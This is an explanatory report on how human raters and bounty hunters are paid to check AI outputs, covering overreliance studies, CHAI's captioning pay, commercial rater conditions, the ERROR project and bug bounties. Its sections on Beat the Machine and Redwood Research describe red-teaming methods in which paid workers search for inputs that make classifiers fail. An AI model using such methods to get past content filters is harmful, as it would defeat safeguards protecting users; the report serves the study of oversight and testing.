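*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found a similar pattern across 3,957 questions on subjects such as deception and unsafe actions by AI systems. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from an AI, each with a short explanation. On questions the AI got wrong, the majority verdict of three raters was right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they saw the AI's suggestions. When the list included the right answer but the AI favoured another, only 11% of raters who picked a listed answer chose the right one in one dataset, and 16% in another.

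The raters could not see which answer the AI favoured, so they were not just following its ranking. They may have found its explanation more persuasive, or the wrong answer may have appealed to people as well as to the AI. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Raters received a flat $15 for about an hour's work, so they had no financial reason to question the suggestions.

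In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when people have time to investigate. They gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct, then saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that the AI was right most of the time but not always. Its accuracy was 75%.

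After their research, participants were right 73–74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by accepting every answer from the AI. They moved towards its answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. Their confidence in the wrong answers rose when they read the AI's explanation and again after they looked for evidence themselves. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right.

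People who weigh evidence correctly should, on average, lose confidence in a false answer as they research it, so the rise suggests confirmation bias. But the AI got only 12 questions wrong, and those may be questions on which online sources also mislead people. The experiment also shows that recording a first judgement is not enough to prevent undue trust. Participants made theirs before doing any research, so they may not have been very attached to it. Recording it may still have helped somewhat, but the experiment could not test this because it had no comparison group that skipped the step.

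Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research, but this did not improve their accuracy. Experts thought only 39% of the questions GPT-4 suggested for the 12 wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Jain and colleagues had more success with AI-selected evidence, so the benefit of such help probably depends on how good the selection is and how hard the subject is to research.

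Recchia and colleagues also questioned an earlier, more optimistic result. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with an AI model answered questions more accurately than either people or the model alone. In the transcripts for the factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. Harder questions may also explain the longer conversations. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, the advantage will disappear once the model knows everything the person knows.

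### Claims that are right for the wrong reason

A rater can correctly judge a program faulty while accepting a false explanation of the fault. For example, a critique might call the /safedir function unsafe because it opens files only for reading. The function is unsafe, but for a different reason, so a programmer who relied on the critique would fix the wrong thing. Paying raters for correct verdicts would still reward a rater who accepted this critique.

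*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) is a group of five datasets that employers could use to test for this. It contains correct and flawed solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors. One part contains arguments about whether a program works. When experts reviewed a mixture of flawed arguments, they correctly explained the problem in 60% of cases, and the best AI model did so in 77%. For arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, the figures fell to 26% for experts and 40% for the best model.

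Some of these failures may be matters of wording, because an AI model decided whether each explanation matched the reference, and the human experts often disagreed with one another. Still, the results suggest that careful raters would struggle to reject realistic false claims. Suppose raters who check catch only 26% of false claims, including the ten planted ones. With 95 true claims in the original batch, the fine would have to rise from $7 to about $23 to make checking worthwhile. Careful raters would then pay about $168 in fines on a batch that earns them $106. An employer should therefore test planted claims on trusted experts before fining anyone for accepting them.

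The models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier. On a set of medical questions, the best one identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single clinician. When an AI is that much better than the rater, a rater who overrules it will often be wrong, so paying for rejections could make the data worse.

### Studies that varied pay

No experiment appears to have varied what raters earn for accepting an AI's critique. The closest studies offered bonuses for accuracy or for good use of an AI, and found little improvement.

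Jain and colleagues offered a bonus for reaching 80% accuracy. Unassisted raters judged 68.9% of the 280 difficult sentences correctly with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Among raters who saw the AI's evidence, accuracy was 72.4% with the bonus and 73.3% without it. Accuracy was also slightly lower with the bonus among raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts. None of these differences was statistically significant. Raters with the bonus spent longer on each sentence, so they seem to have tried harder without becoming more accurate.

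The bonus did not reduce undue trust in the AI either. On sentences the AI got wrong, unassisted raters were right 67% of the time with the bonus and 61% without it, a barely significant difference. Without the bonus, the odds of being right on these sentences were a little under half as high for raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts as for unassisted raters. With the bonus, they were about a third as high. Jain and colleagues had expected the bonus to reduce overreliance, because an earlier study by Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher rewards did so.

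The 80% target may have been too hard. A rater who is right 70% of the time and judges 14 sentences, about an hour's work, has a 16% chance of reaching it. Raising their accuracy to 80% would increase that chance to 45%, but even the most helpful form of assistance improved accuracy by only 6 points. The researchers ran the groups that had both assistance and a bonus a week after the others, so timing may have affected the comparison.

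The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two other bonuses. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four questions each after chatting with GPT-3.5. All of them could earn £6 if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the model became at least 10 percentage points more accurate, but only half knew this. Knowing about the bonus had no significant effect on their answers. This is a weak test, since people could hardly tell what would earn the money. Nobody earned it, although one participant's method raised accuracy by 9.9 points.

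The researchers changed the pay partway through the main experiment. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 for each question they completed, whether or not they were right. The other 39 earned the same plus $15 for each correct answer. Among participants without the AI's research questions, accuracy was 74% under both schemes. Among those with them, it rose from 72% to 75%. The researchers did not assign the pay schemes at random, and they changed the instructions at the same time, so the rise may have nothing to do with the bonus.

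This bonus also paid well for agreement. It covered 45 of the 48 questions, and a participant who accepted every AI answer could expect to earn about $500. An extra 5 percentage points of accuracy would have added only about $34. But participants could not skip the research, because they had to submit screen recordings.

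## Annotation projects in operation

Employers seldom publish their rules for paying raters. One exception is CHAI (Critique-based Human-AI Oversight), a video-captioning project at Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. It pays reviewers more when they find flaws in other people's work. Companies that sell ratings to AI developers disclose much less. Most of what outsiders know about pay at these companies comes from workers, job advertisements and journalists.

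### How CHAI checks its captions

Cen and colleagues set up CHAI to produce detailed captions for video clips lasting about six seconds. They use the captions to train AI models that describe or generate video. Each clip needs five captions, covering its subject, scene, motion, spatial layout and camera work.

An AI model drafts each caption, and an annotator looks for flaws in it. For a clip of a diver, the draft described his legs as bent in mid-air. The annotator wrote that his legs stay straight, that he flips to face the camera, and that the clip continues after the splash to show him under water. The model then rewrote the caption to follow this critique. Annotators can revise a critique until they are happy with the caption. A reviewer then checks the critique and the caption and corrects any remaining errors. Annotators can appeal a correction to the managers, who are among the paper's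 authors. The managers also check some of the reviewers' work at random.

### What CHAI pays

Annotators earn a base pay of $30 for each set of ten clips, which contains 50 captions. This rises by $5 if every task in the set reaches 90% accuracy, and falls by $5, $10 or $15 if any task drops to 70%, 50% or 30%. Reviewers earn at least $15 per set, and more when the annotator's accuracy is lower.

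| Lowest accuracy on any task in the set | Annotator | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | $35 | $15 | $50 |
| Between 70% and 90% | $30 | $20 | $50 |
| 70% or less | $25 | $25 | $50 |
| 50% or less | $20 | $30 | $50 |
| 30% or less | $15 | $35 | $50 |

The two payments always add up to $50, so every dollar the annotator loses goes to the reviewer. In effect, the reviewer earns a reward *B* for confirmed flaws and the annotator pays an equal penalty *M* for leaving them in.

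Cen and colleagues do not define a task or explain how they calculate accuracy. A task is probably one of the five kinds of caption, with ten captions of each kind in a set, and accuracy is probably the share of those ten that the reviewer leaves unchanged. If so, the first correction to the spatial captions doesn't change anyone's pay, but the second, third, fifth and seventh each move $5 from the annotator to the reviewer. A reviewer would then earn an extra $5 for correcting two spatial captions but nothing extra for correcting five captions, one of each kind.

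The work takes an average of 15 minutes per clip. If all of that is the annotator's time, a set takes two and a half hours, and annotators earn $12 an hour at base pay, $14 with the bonus and $6 after the largest deduction.

### What the pay encourages

Annotators have good reason to look for flaws, because the AI's drafts contain many. On a five-point scale where only a 5 means nothing needs changing, the drafts' average scores ranged from 3.3 for spatial captions to 4.4 for camera captions. An annotator who accepted every draft unread would probably lose most or all of the $20 at stake.

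However, $15 for a few minutes of clicking is a better hourly rate than $35 for two and a half hours of work, so the deductions alone can't prevent rushing. CHAI also stops some annotators early if their accuracy stays low, and has them correct their own work or do more training. Those who reach 80–90% accuracy on three sets in a row, and finish at least one set a day, may become reviewers.

Annotators have already removed most of the flaws, so reviewers have less reason to look for them, which is the verifier's dilemma. Cen and colleagues report that 95% of captions are accurate after one round of critique and revision. If the other 5% contain errors scattered at random, and the reading of "accuracy" above is right, a reviewer who found every error would earn an average of only about $2 more per set than one who approved everything unread. At the annotators' base rate, $2 pays for ten minutes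 of work, or one minute per clip. If 20% of captions contained errors, the average gain would be about $10.

The true error rate may be higher than 5%. Captions went through an average of 1.0 to 1.4 rounds, depending on the kind of caption, whereas a second round for 5% of captions would raise the average only to 1.05.

The scheme also gives reviewers a motive to report flaws that aren't there, because the reviewer seems to measure the annotator's accuracy. Cen and colleagues explain that annotators earn the bonus when reviewers find no errors and lose it when reviewers fix something. A reviewer who wants more money could make minor corrections to many captions that are already good. In one published critique, for example, an annotator objected to the word "faceted" for a wall that was "geometrically patterned".

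The penalty for getting a correction wrong is mostly lost time. If a manager finds major problems, the reviewer has to redo the whole batch, and three such incidents lead to suspension. Suppose redoing a batch takes $15 worth of the reviewer's time, and false corrections bring in $5. If we ignore the risk of suspension, the false corrections pay off as long as the chance of being caught is below 25%. Trivial corrections may not count as major problems.

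Appeals help here because an annotator who has lost $5 to a false correction has a reason to complain. The fixed total should also make managers fairer judges, because a set costs them $50 whichever side they take. But nobody appeals when a reviewer misses an error, so only a random check by a manager can uncover it. Cen and colleagues do not report how often managers make these checks, how many annotators appeal or how many succeed, so it is hard to judge how well these measures keep reviewers accurate.

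An annotator and a reviewer who know each other cannot get more money out of the project by agreeing to hide or invent flaws, because their combined pay would still be $50. This is an advantage over schemes that pay a reviewer the same for any verdict. But the pair could still collect the $50 for very little work if the annotator accepts the AI's drafts and the reviewer approves them. Some of the roughly 20 caption writers and 8 reviewers probably do know each other, and only the managers' checks guard against such collusion.

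### Whether review improved the data

Cen and colleagues trained the same AI model on different versions of the critiques and captions. In the table, the caption and critique scores measure how closely the model's text matched the wording of a reference text. The middle column shows how often the model rated a final caption above the AI's first draft. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used in training | Caption score | Picked the better caption | Critique score |
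|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' critiques after review | 18.2 | 89.8% | 41.7 |
| Annotators' critiques before review | 14.8 | 73.1% | 35.7 |
| Reviewed critiques with the fixes removed | 13.4 | 67.2% | 32.9 |
| Reviewed critiques with points left out | 12.5 | 56.6% | 28.7 |
| Reviewed critiques with false points added | 12.1 | 47.1% | 21.9 |
| Critiques by the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7 | 62.0% | 26.2 |

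Review made a large difference on all three measures. Part of the difference may be stylistic, because the reference texts had been through the same review, and a model trained on reviewed captions would have learned the reviewers' preferred wording.

False points in the critiques did more harm than missing ones, which suggests that paying raters for flaws without penalizing false alarms is risky. However, the researchers used an AI model to add false points and delete true ones, and adding one false point may change a critique more than deleting one true point.

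The comparison with unreviewed critiques measures what the reviewers' corrections added. None of these results shows what the pay scheme achieved, because the annotators who wrote the unreviewed critiques were already working under it and expected a reviewer to check their work. Reviewers paid a flat $25 a set might have made just as many corrections. To test this, the project would have had to pay some reviewers that way and compare their corrections with the others'.

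These workers were also so heavily selected and trained that they may have taken care whatever the bonus was. More than 600 people with experience in film, games or design applied, and about 20 ended up writing captions. They had to pass several exams on camera work, complete 300 clips of simpler labelling and study captions by experts. New annotators typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy. At $50 a set, captioning and reviewing 4,000 clips would cost about $20,000, and Cen and colleagues describe training as the project's largest single cost.

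Before this, the researchers had asked untrained online workers to describe the clips from scratch. Those captions averaged 3.2 out of 5, below the 3.9 for the AI's drafts. CHAI's finished captions scored 5.0, but the judges were the project's own best annotators, and they seem to have been generous. The finished caption for the diver still praises "his athletic form and the precision of his dive", although the project's rules exclude subjective impressions. The annotator, the reviewer and the researchers who chose the example all seem to have missed it.

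### Rates and time limits at commercial firms

The companies that recruit raters for AI developers work in two main ways, according to the Dutch research group SOMO. Outsourcing firms such as Telus Digital and Appen usually employ or contract people to deliver a service to a client. Platforms such as Mercor and Scale AI draw on large pools of online workers, who work project by project or task by task.

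Advertised rates vary widely. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gave a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates on December 5, 2026. For work in law, medicine and finance open to US residents, the same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* gave a median of $300 on one platform and $24 on another. The choice of platform can therefore affect a rater's pay much more than any plausible bonus.

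Workers report lower pay in surveys. Communications Workers of America and TechEquity surveyed 160 workers between April and July 2025 and found a median wage of $15 an hour. They tested the questions on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks. They also interviewed 15 of the respondents. The most common employers were Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize, and many of the workers quoted rate Google's products. People with complaints are probably more likely to answer a union's survey, so its percentages may overstate how common each problem is. The survey is better evidence that the problems exist. The published report includes no replies from the companies.

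Most of these workers earn an hourly wage, but 69% also have a target time for each task. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skip tasks or pass them on because the target is too short. One Telus worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. Anyone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Another Telus rater earned $14 an hour. At that rate the task pays $1.17, which works out to $7 an hour for a rater who spends ten minutes on it and 39 cents an hour for one who watches a full three-hour video.

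Workers are also not paid for some of their time. In the survey, 26% were not paid for training (56% among independent contractors), and 53% were not paid for the tests that qualify them for work. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of workers in the Global South, which found that 34% of the time they spent on a platform was unpaid. Only 13% of the surveyed workers said they never receive tasks they have not been trained for. CHAI, by contrast, paid people for months while they learned.

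### Quality scores and removal

Commercial firms measure quality, some with the methods described earlier. A Telus worker said the company scores raters every week on quality-control tasks, which sound like golden questions. A GlobalLogic worker reported a target of 97% accuracy and said the written guidance did not cover the range of AI answers raters had to judge.

Workers often don't know what the scores mean. Only 14% of those surveyed found it completely clear what they had to achieve to stay in good standing, while 36% found it very unclear. A former Outlier worker with business expertise said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their answer. Managers discouraged appeals, which take staff time, and told people to raise their average by doing more good work instead. This can improve a worker's score, but it leaves the wrong verdict in the data.

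Some employers also monitor people while they work. GIZ (2026), Germany's development agency, describes systems that track data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time. Mercor required one new recruit to install monitoring software, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". An employer could use such records to pay directly for careful checking, but there is no sign that any does. The workers quoted mostly experience monitoring as pressure to work quickly.

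The usual penalty for poor work is loss of access to further work. In the union's survey, 31% of workers had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid while suspended. (The report also describes the 31% as "nearly a quarter", so one of the two figures is wrong.) Some vendors' automated systems flag workers who miss a target. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months over an unspecified breach of the guidelines, received what looked like a template reply from the support team, and returned only because a manager stepped in.

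A suspension can be a very large penalty. At the survey's median wage and hours, a worker earns $435 a week, so three months without work costs about $5,700. If missing a flaw raised the chance of such a suspension by one in a thousand, each miss would cost the rater $5.70 on average. But the threat encourages careful checking only if missing flaws leads to suspension. If speed targets or unexplained flags are more likely to cause it, workers will protect themselves against those first.

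The threat is also weaker when the work may disappear anyway. The recruit in the 凤凰网 feature, who uses the name Katya, spent hours on each task, writing model answers and lists of criteria for judging them. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and then cancelled it. When another offer came, with 45 minutes' notice on a Sunday evening, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep. Fear of losing work made her work longer but not necessarily more carefully, and people miss more when they are tired.

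Good work did not protect people in larger groups either. *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, Briefly's summary of Business Insider's reporting, says that in November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. Mercor cited "project scope changes". Several contractors said they had recently been told the project would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered people a similar project for less money. *Short Changed*, by Wilkins, also reports the lower rates. A Mercor spokesperson called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say which details were wrong. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, declined to comment when The Nation (2025) reported on conditions there.

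Firms also remove people for using AI. *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that several contractors who helped to train OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this. It cites internal documents about agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their work for AI-assisted shortcuts. By contrast, Andrew Lauzon, who rates for GlobalLogic and belongs to the Alphabet Workers Union, said in an interview quoted in the union's report that managers told raters to ask Google's Gemini when they didn't know something. An hour of independent research would have meant fewer ratings. A rater who does this is paid to pass on an AI's opinion, and a bonus for accuracy wouldn't help much while the time limit stayed at five minutes.

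### Payment for making a model fail

No public source appears to document a commercial firm that pays raters a fixed sum for each flaw they find. The closest account comes from a former worker at Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, who spoke to the union's researchers. On one project, workers had two hours to write prompts until the AI "broke", and if it didn't, they earned nothing for that time.

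On a project like this, a worker with a 50% chance of success earns, on average, half the advertised rate, and less as the model improves. The deadline also encourages workers to submit doubtful cases. Someone who has found no failure after an hour and fifty minutes may earn nothing otherwise, and loses nothing by submitting a doubtful case unless rejected cases are fined. Workers also have a strong incentive to reuse tricks that have worked before, which tells the developer little that is new.

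The account comes from one anonymous person, and Outlier's recruitment pages confirm only part of it. *Outsmart Artificial Intelligence with Your Human Brilliance* asks for advanced problems that current AI models cannot solve, and *Challenge AI with Domain-Specific Visual Reasoning* asks for prompts that will "stump" a model. Elsewhere Outlier promises weekly pay "based on work completed", which could mean that an unsuccessful attempt earns nothing, but could equally mean ordinary payment by the task.

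Hourly pay is common for this kind of work. According to AITraining.jobs, the median advertised rate for red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, was $90 an hour for US residents in early December 2026. Its medians for individual platforms ranged from $50 at Mercor to $150 at AfterQuery. These figures exclude jobs advertised without an hourly rate, so they can't show how many firms pay by result.

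Datacurve, which sells coding data, pays by result. According to Sacra's *Bounty-Based Coding for Correctness*, a profile written for investors, its engineers earn money only when their work passes tests and a reviewer's checks, and some tasks are ones AI models have failed. This pays people for writing correct code, which a test can often confirm easily, rather than for reporting flaws in other people's code.

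Other firms may pay raters to find flaws without outsiders knowing. Workers usually learn the terms only after joining a project, and many have signed non-disclosure agreements. According to GIZ, these agreements routinely stop workers from reporting even harm they have suffered.

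## Bounties and contests for errors

A bounty pays for a result, regardless of who produces it or how long it takes. Software companies, for example, invite outsiders to look for security flaws and pay for the real ones. Sponsors usually publish their terms, because outsiders want to know how much a flaw pays before they start looking. An ordinary bounty pays nothing for an unsuccessful search, but some schemes also pay people for trying.

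### Paying for mistakes in published papers

In February 2024 the psychologist Malte Elson and two colleagues launched ERROR at the University of Bern. The project pays reviewers to look for mistakes in highly cited psychology papers, including their data and code. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes Elson's example of why it is needed. A 2010 paper by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff influenced austerity policies in Europe. Three years later, a student trying to reproduce its results for a class found that a key calculation covered only 15 of the 20 countries it should have. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but stood by their overall conclusion. Elson thinks science should not depend on chance to find such errors.

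ERROR pays both the reviewer and the paper's authors, in Swiss francs.

| | Reviewer | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | up to 1,000 | 250 |
| If the reviewer finds minor errors or none | a small bonus for any errors | a further 250 |
| If the reviewer finds serious errors | a bonus of up to 2,500 | nothing more |

Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reports slightly different terms. A reviewer who finds nothing earns at least $285 (about 250 francs), and one who finds significant errors earns more than $1,000. Recommending that the paper be retracted earns another $2,835 (about 2,500 francs). If a careful check takes 20 hours, the minimum works out to 12.50 francs an hour. If a reviewer thinks one paper in a hundred deserves retraction, the retraction bonus adds an average of only 25 francs per paper.

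The University of Bern has given the project 250,000 francs for four years, and the team planned to review 100 papers, which allows 2,500 francs per paper. At the top fee, a paper with no errors costs 1,500 francs and one that earns the largest bonus costs 3,750. The grant would therefore cover all 100 reviews if up to 44 earned the largest bonus, the others earned none, and the project had no other expenses.

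A reviewer who earns more for serious errors has a reason to exaggerate them. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the project, not the reviewer, decides how severe each finding is. But the project also has an interest in the rating, because a lower one saves it money, while a serious error strengthens its case that research funders should pay for such checks.

Authors and reviewers could also cheat together. A reader of *The ERROR project*, a July 2025 post about the scheme on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, asked whether an author could plant a mistake for a friend to find and then split the money. One of the project's leaders replied that authors may not nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. Elson added that the paper would first have to become influential, which makes this a poor way to earn a few thousand francs. Bounties that don't require work to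 be cited or used first would lack this protection.

### What ERROR has found

The first review, published in May 2024, covered a 2018 paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to measure people's ability to stop an action. The Transmitter interviewed Wessel and the reviewer, Russell Poldrack of Stanford, for *Bounty hunting for blunders*. Poldrack concentrated on the paper's survey of earlier studies and checked 10% of those studies. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some studies Wessel had overlooked, and some numbers he had copied incorrectly. None of these affected the paper's results, and the journal's editor decided no correction was necessary.

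After the paper passed a paid check with only minor errors, Wessel had his trainees check all the studies again. They found more mistakes and made new ones. Wessel calculated a 52% chance that he and a trainee had both made the same error somewhere and never caught it. Nature later reported that he had used a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that at least one error remained in the data.

ERROR (2025) announced a more serious finding in January 2025. The political scientist Will Lowe had reviewed a 2018 paper by Eric Hehman and colleagues that linked police use of lethal force to racial bias in the surrounding region. The project found that a major error affected one of the paper's core conclusions and recommended that the authors seek a correction. The authors accepted the review graciously, and several other researchers praised them for it.

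By July 2025 the project had published four reviews. At its planned pace, it would have published about 35. Only the review of Hehman's paper reported a major error. Few authors had answered the project's requests. Nature reported that, as of August 2024, authors had agreed to a review for only 17 of the 134 selected papers. Some authors had lost their data, and others said they could not legally share it.

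Consent also makes the results hard to generalise. Authors who keep tidy records and suspect no problems are probably more willing to let a stranger inspect their work. Wessel is also not typical, because he went to college with Elson and the two chose the paper together. One major error in four reviews is therefore a poor guide to how common such errors are in psychology, which the project is partly meant to estimate.

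Suitable reviewers are scarce too. They need to have no conflict of interest and enough technical skill to recognise unusual mistakes, sometimes more than the authors have. Many who meet these requirements are doctoral students or recently qualified researchers, whose careers could suffer if they embarrassed someone senior. For them, the cost of checking *c* includes this risk as well as their time. A reviewer who sees a 1% chance of losing a job worth 50,000 francs would want an extra 500 francs to offset it, which is twice the minimum fee that Pesquisa FAPESP reported.

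Money could still attract some of them. Wessel suggested that a junior researcher earning $58,000 a year might agree to look for a mistake in a prominent paper for $1,000, or about 36 hours' pay. Poldrack agreed that strong enough incentives could work, but he doubted that journals could find enough people to check every paper before publication. The project has also tried to increase the supply of people who can find errors. One of its leaders, Ian Hussey, began teaching a master's course on error detection in 2023.

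### Paying more for confident mistakes

A company that uses an AI model can offer bounties for the model's mistakes. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes an early version of this, used on two models that classified web pages for advertisers. One model was built to detect hate speech and the other adult content, so that companies could keep their advertisements off such pages.

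The mistakes that worried the advertisers most were very rare, because fewer than one web page in 1,000 contained hate speech. If a model misses 5% of such pages, an inspector checking pages at random would have to look at about 20,000 to find one that it missed, which would cost $200 at a cent per page. The inspector would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the model had wrongly flagged.

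The researchers instead asked workers on Mechanical Turk to search for pages that the model would misclassify. Workers earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted, plus a bonus of up to 50 cents for each one the model got wrong. The researchers separately recruited trusted people to decide what each page contained.

The first version worked badly because workers waited between a few minutes and a few hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so they could not tell whether they were searching in the right way. The researchers then showed them the model's verdict immediately and awarded provisional points, which were converted to money once a judge confirmed the mistake.

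This caused two new problems. Workers found it easiest to look through pages the model had flagged and pick out the harmless ones, which earned as much as finding hate speech the model had missed. Some also submitted random addresses and always claimed the model was wrong. The scheme had no fine *F* for a false alarm, so a worker lost nothing by trying, and a careless judge might have approved a few of these submissions.

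Splitting the work in two solved much of this. In one task, people looked only for offensive pages that the model had passed, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it had flagged. The software could then reject many useless submissions without a judge. For example, if the task was to find missed hate speech, it rejected any page that the model had clearly labelled as hate speech.

Finally, the researchers tied the bonus to the model's confidence. Suppose a worker submits a page of racist abuse, and a judge confirms that it is hate speech. If the model was completely confident that the page was harmless, the worker earns the full 50 cents. If it was 75% confident, a proportional bonus is

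0.75 × 50 cents = 37.5 cents.

Workers could also earn a small bonus when the model classified a page correctly but with low confidence, for instance if it gave a page of hate speech only a 60% chance of being hate speech.

The formula was meant to reward people for finding mistakes that the company would otherwise never suspect. A company can find its model's doubtful cases by sorting pages by confidence, but nothing in the model's output marks a confident mistake. The formula is also easy to apply because the software already has the model's confidence score, whereas ERROR has to judge the severity of every finding. But confidence does not measure harm, since a model can be highly confident and wrong about a page that hardly anyone will visit.

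Attenberg and colleagues compared the contest with the usual way of checking such a model, in which people inspect a sample spread evenly over all confidence levels.

| Share of pages on which the model was wrong | Sample | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | more than 25% |

For hate speech, judges had to examine about 11 sampled pages to confirm one mistake by the model, compared with about 4 contest submissions. In about a quarter of the mistakes that workers found, the model had been completely confident that an offensive page was harmless. In most of the mistakes from the sample, the model had little confidence in its answer.

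These percentages do not measure how often the model was wrong in normal use, because workers chose pages they expected it to get wrong. The two methods also found different kinds of mistake. A new model trained on mistakes from the contest sorted other contest mistakes fairly well but did poorly on those from the sample, and a model trained on the sample's mistakes showed the reverse pattern. The contest therefore exposed whole areas that the original model handled badly, rather than isolated oddities, but it could not replace the sample.

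The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the bonus. Earlier versions of the contest paid the same bonus for every mistake, but the researchers don't report how many mistakes workers found in those versions or how confident the model had been in them. They also don't describe a version with flat pay, so workers might have found many of the same pages just because they were asked to look.

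### When failures become harder to find

When a developer trains a model on the failures people have found, the model improves and the next failure takes longer to find. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They trained a small language model as a filter to reject any story sentence in which a character was injured. They then hired contractors, mainly through the freelance website Upwork and the data company Surge, to write injuries that the filter would miss.

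Contractors using software tools needed about 13 minutes to find a failure before the filter had trained on any of these failures, and about 26 minutes afterwards. Redwood put the cost before this training at roughly $8 per failure, which works out to about $37 an hour. This suggests that time was the main expense, although contractors may also have been paid for each failure they found.

If Redwood had paid contractors only a bounty of $8 per failure, their earnings would have fallen from $37 to about $18 an hour as the filter improved. To keep the same people, Redwood would have had to double the bounty and keep raising it after every round of training. Hourly pay avoids this problem, but it relies on contractors to keep trying when failures become scarce.

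A contractor's sentence counted as a success only if the filter gave it less than a 5% chance of describing an injury and other people then confirmed that it did describe one. In the final tests, two people checked each sentence and a third settled any disagreement. The human checks mattered because contractors tended to write borderline cases, such as a vague hint that someone had once been hurt. They did this especially when the filter was hard to fool, since borderline cases were the easiest to get past it.

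Feedback reduced the problem. Ziegler and colleagues showed contractors how others had labelled some of their sentences, and the share that counted as injuries rose from 40% to 70%, with another 20% labelled "unsure" by the end. Many of the accepted sentences were still borderline. A bounty would probably have made this worse, since a borderline success would have earned as much as a clear one.

The tools also affected how many failures a given amount of money could buy. In an informal test, one contractor found a failure every 20 minutes with the main tool, but only one in three and a half hours without it. In a later, more careful comparison, Redwood found that the tools only about doubled contractors' speed. If one person has much better tools than the others, a fixed bounty will overpay that person or fail to interest anyone else.

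Several datasets also consist of examples that people wrote to make a model fail. One is Adversarial NLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. According to Ziegler and colleagues, people in most of those projects could easily find failures without help. Redwood chose a simpler task, on which failures became rare enough that finding them was a problem. This is closer to the situation of a developer whose model is already good.

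### Software bug bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty usually publishes rules about which products are covered and what counts as a flaw, and it pays more for more dangerous flaws. These severity tiers address the multitask problem, because a single price would lead everybody to look for the easiest flaws. They also give people a reason to argue that a minor flaw is serious, so the company needs reviewers who can tell the difference.

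It is less clear how strongly people respond to the size of the reward. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), a study of Google's programme, one of the largest in the world, notes that bug bounties have contributed significantly to security over the past decade, but that little is known about how rewards affect what they produce. Their success is therefore not evidence for any particular level of payment.

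Many reports are invalid. *From Reviewers' Lens*, a 2025 study of why reviewers reject reports, collected 9,942 reports from HackerOne, a website that runs bounties for other organisations, and 1,400 of them were invalid. The researchers assembled the reports to test whether AI models could recognise invalid ones, so the 86% that were valid is not a reliable estimate of the usual acceptance rate.

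Duplicates add to the reviewers' work. Bounties commonly pay only the first person to report a flaw. Suppose *n* people look for the same flaw, each finds it with probability *r*, and each finder is equally likely to be first. Each person's average earnings from a bounty *B* are

*B* × (1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ) / *n*.

If ten people compete for a $1,000 bounty on an easy flaw and each has a 30% chance of finding it, each can expect to earn $97, about two thirds less than the $300 expected by someone searching alone. On average, three of them will find it, so reviewers will typically have two duplicates to reject. If the flaw is hard and each person has a 1% chance, competition reduces expected earnings by less than 5%, from $10 to $9.56.

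Paying only the first person to report a flaw encourages skilled people to look for unusual flaws, or to move to a newly launched bounty where nobody has yet claimed the easy ones. It is harsh on everyone else, because someone who spends a week finding a real flaw may earn nothing if somebody else reported it an hour earlier. Raters who depend on regular pay could hardly accept such terms.

### Who pays for reading the reports

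The website huntr pays bounty hunters for finding security flaws in open-source software, which has public code and is often maintained by volunteers. These maintainers have to review the hunters' reports, even though they don't offer the bounties. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) studied them in *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*. Historically, such maintainers have had no background in security and little or no money to pay hunters. Huntr pays only after a maintainer has fixed a valid flaw, so a plausible claim isn't enough to earn the reward, but maintainers still have to read the claims that turn out to be wrong.

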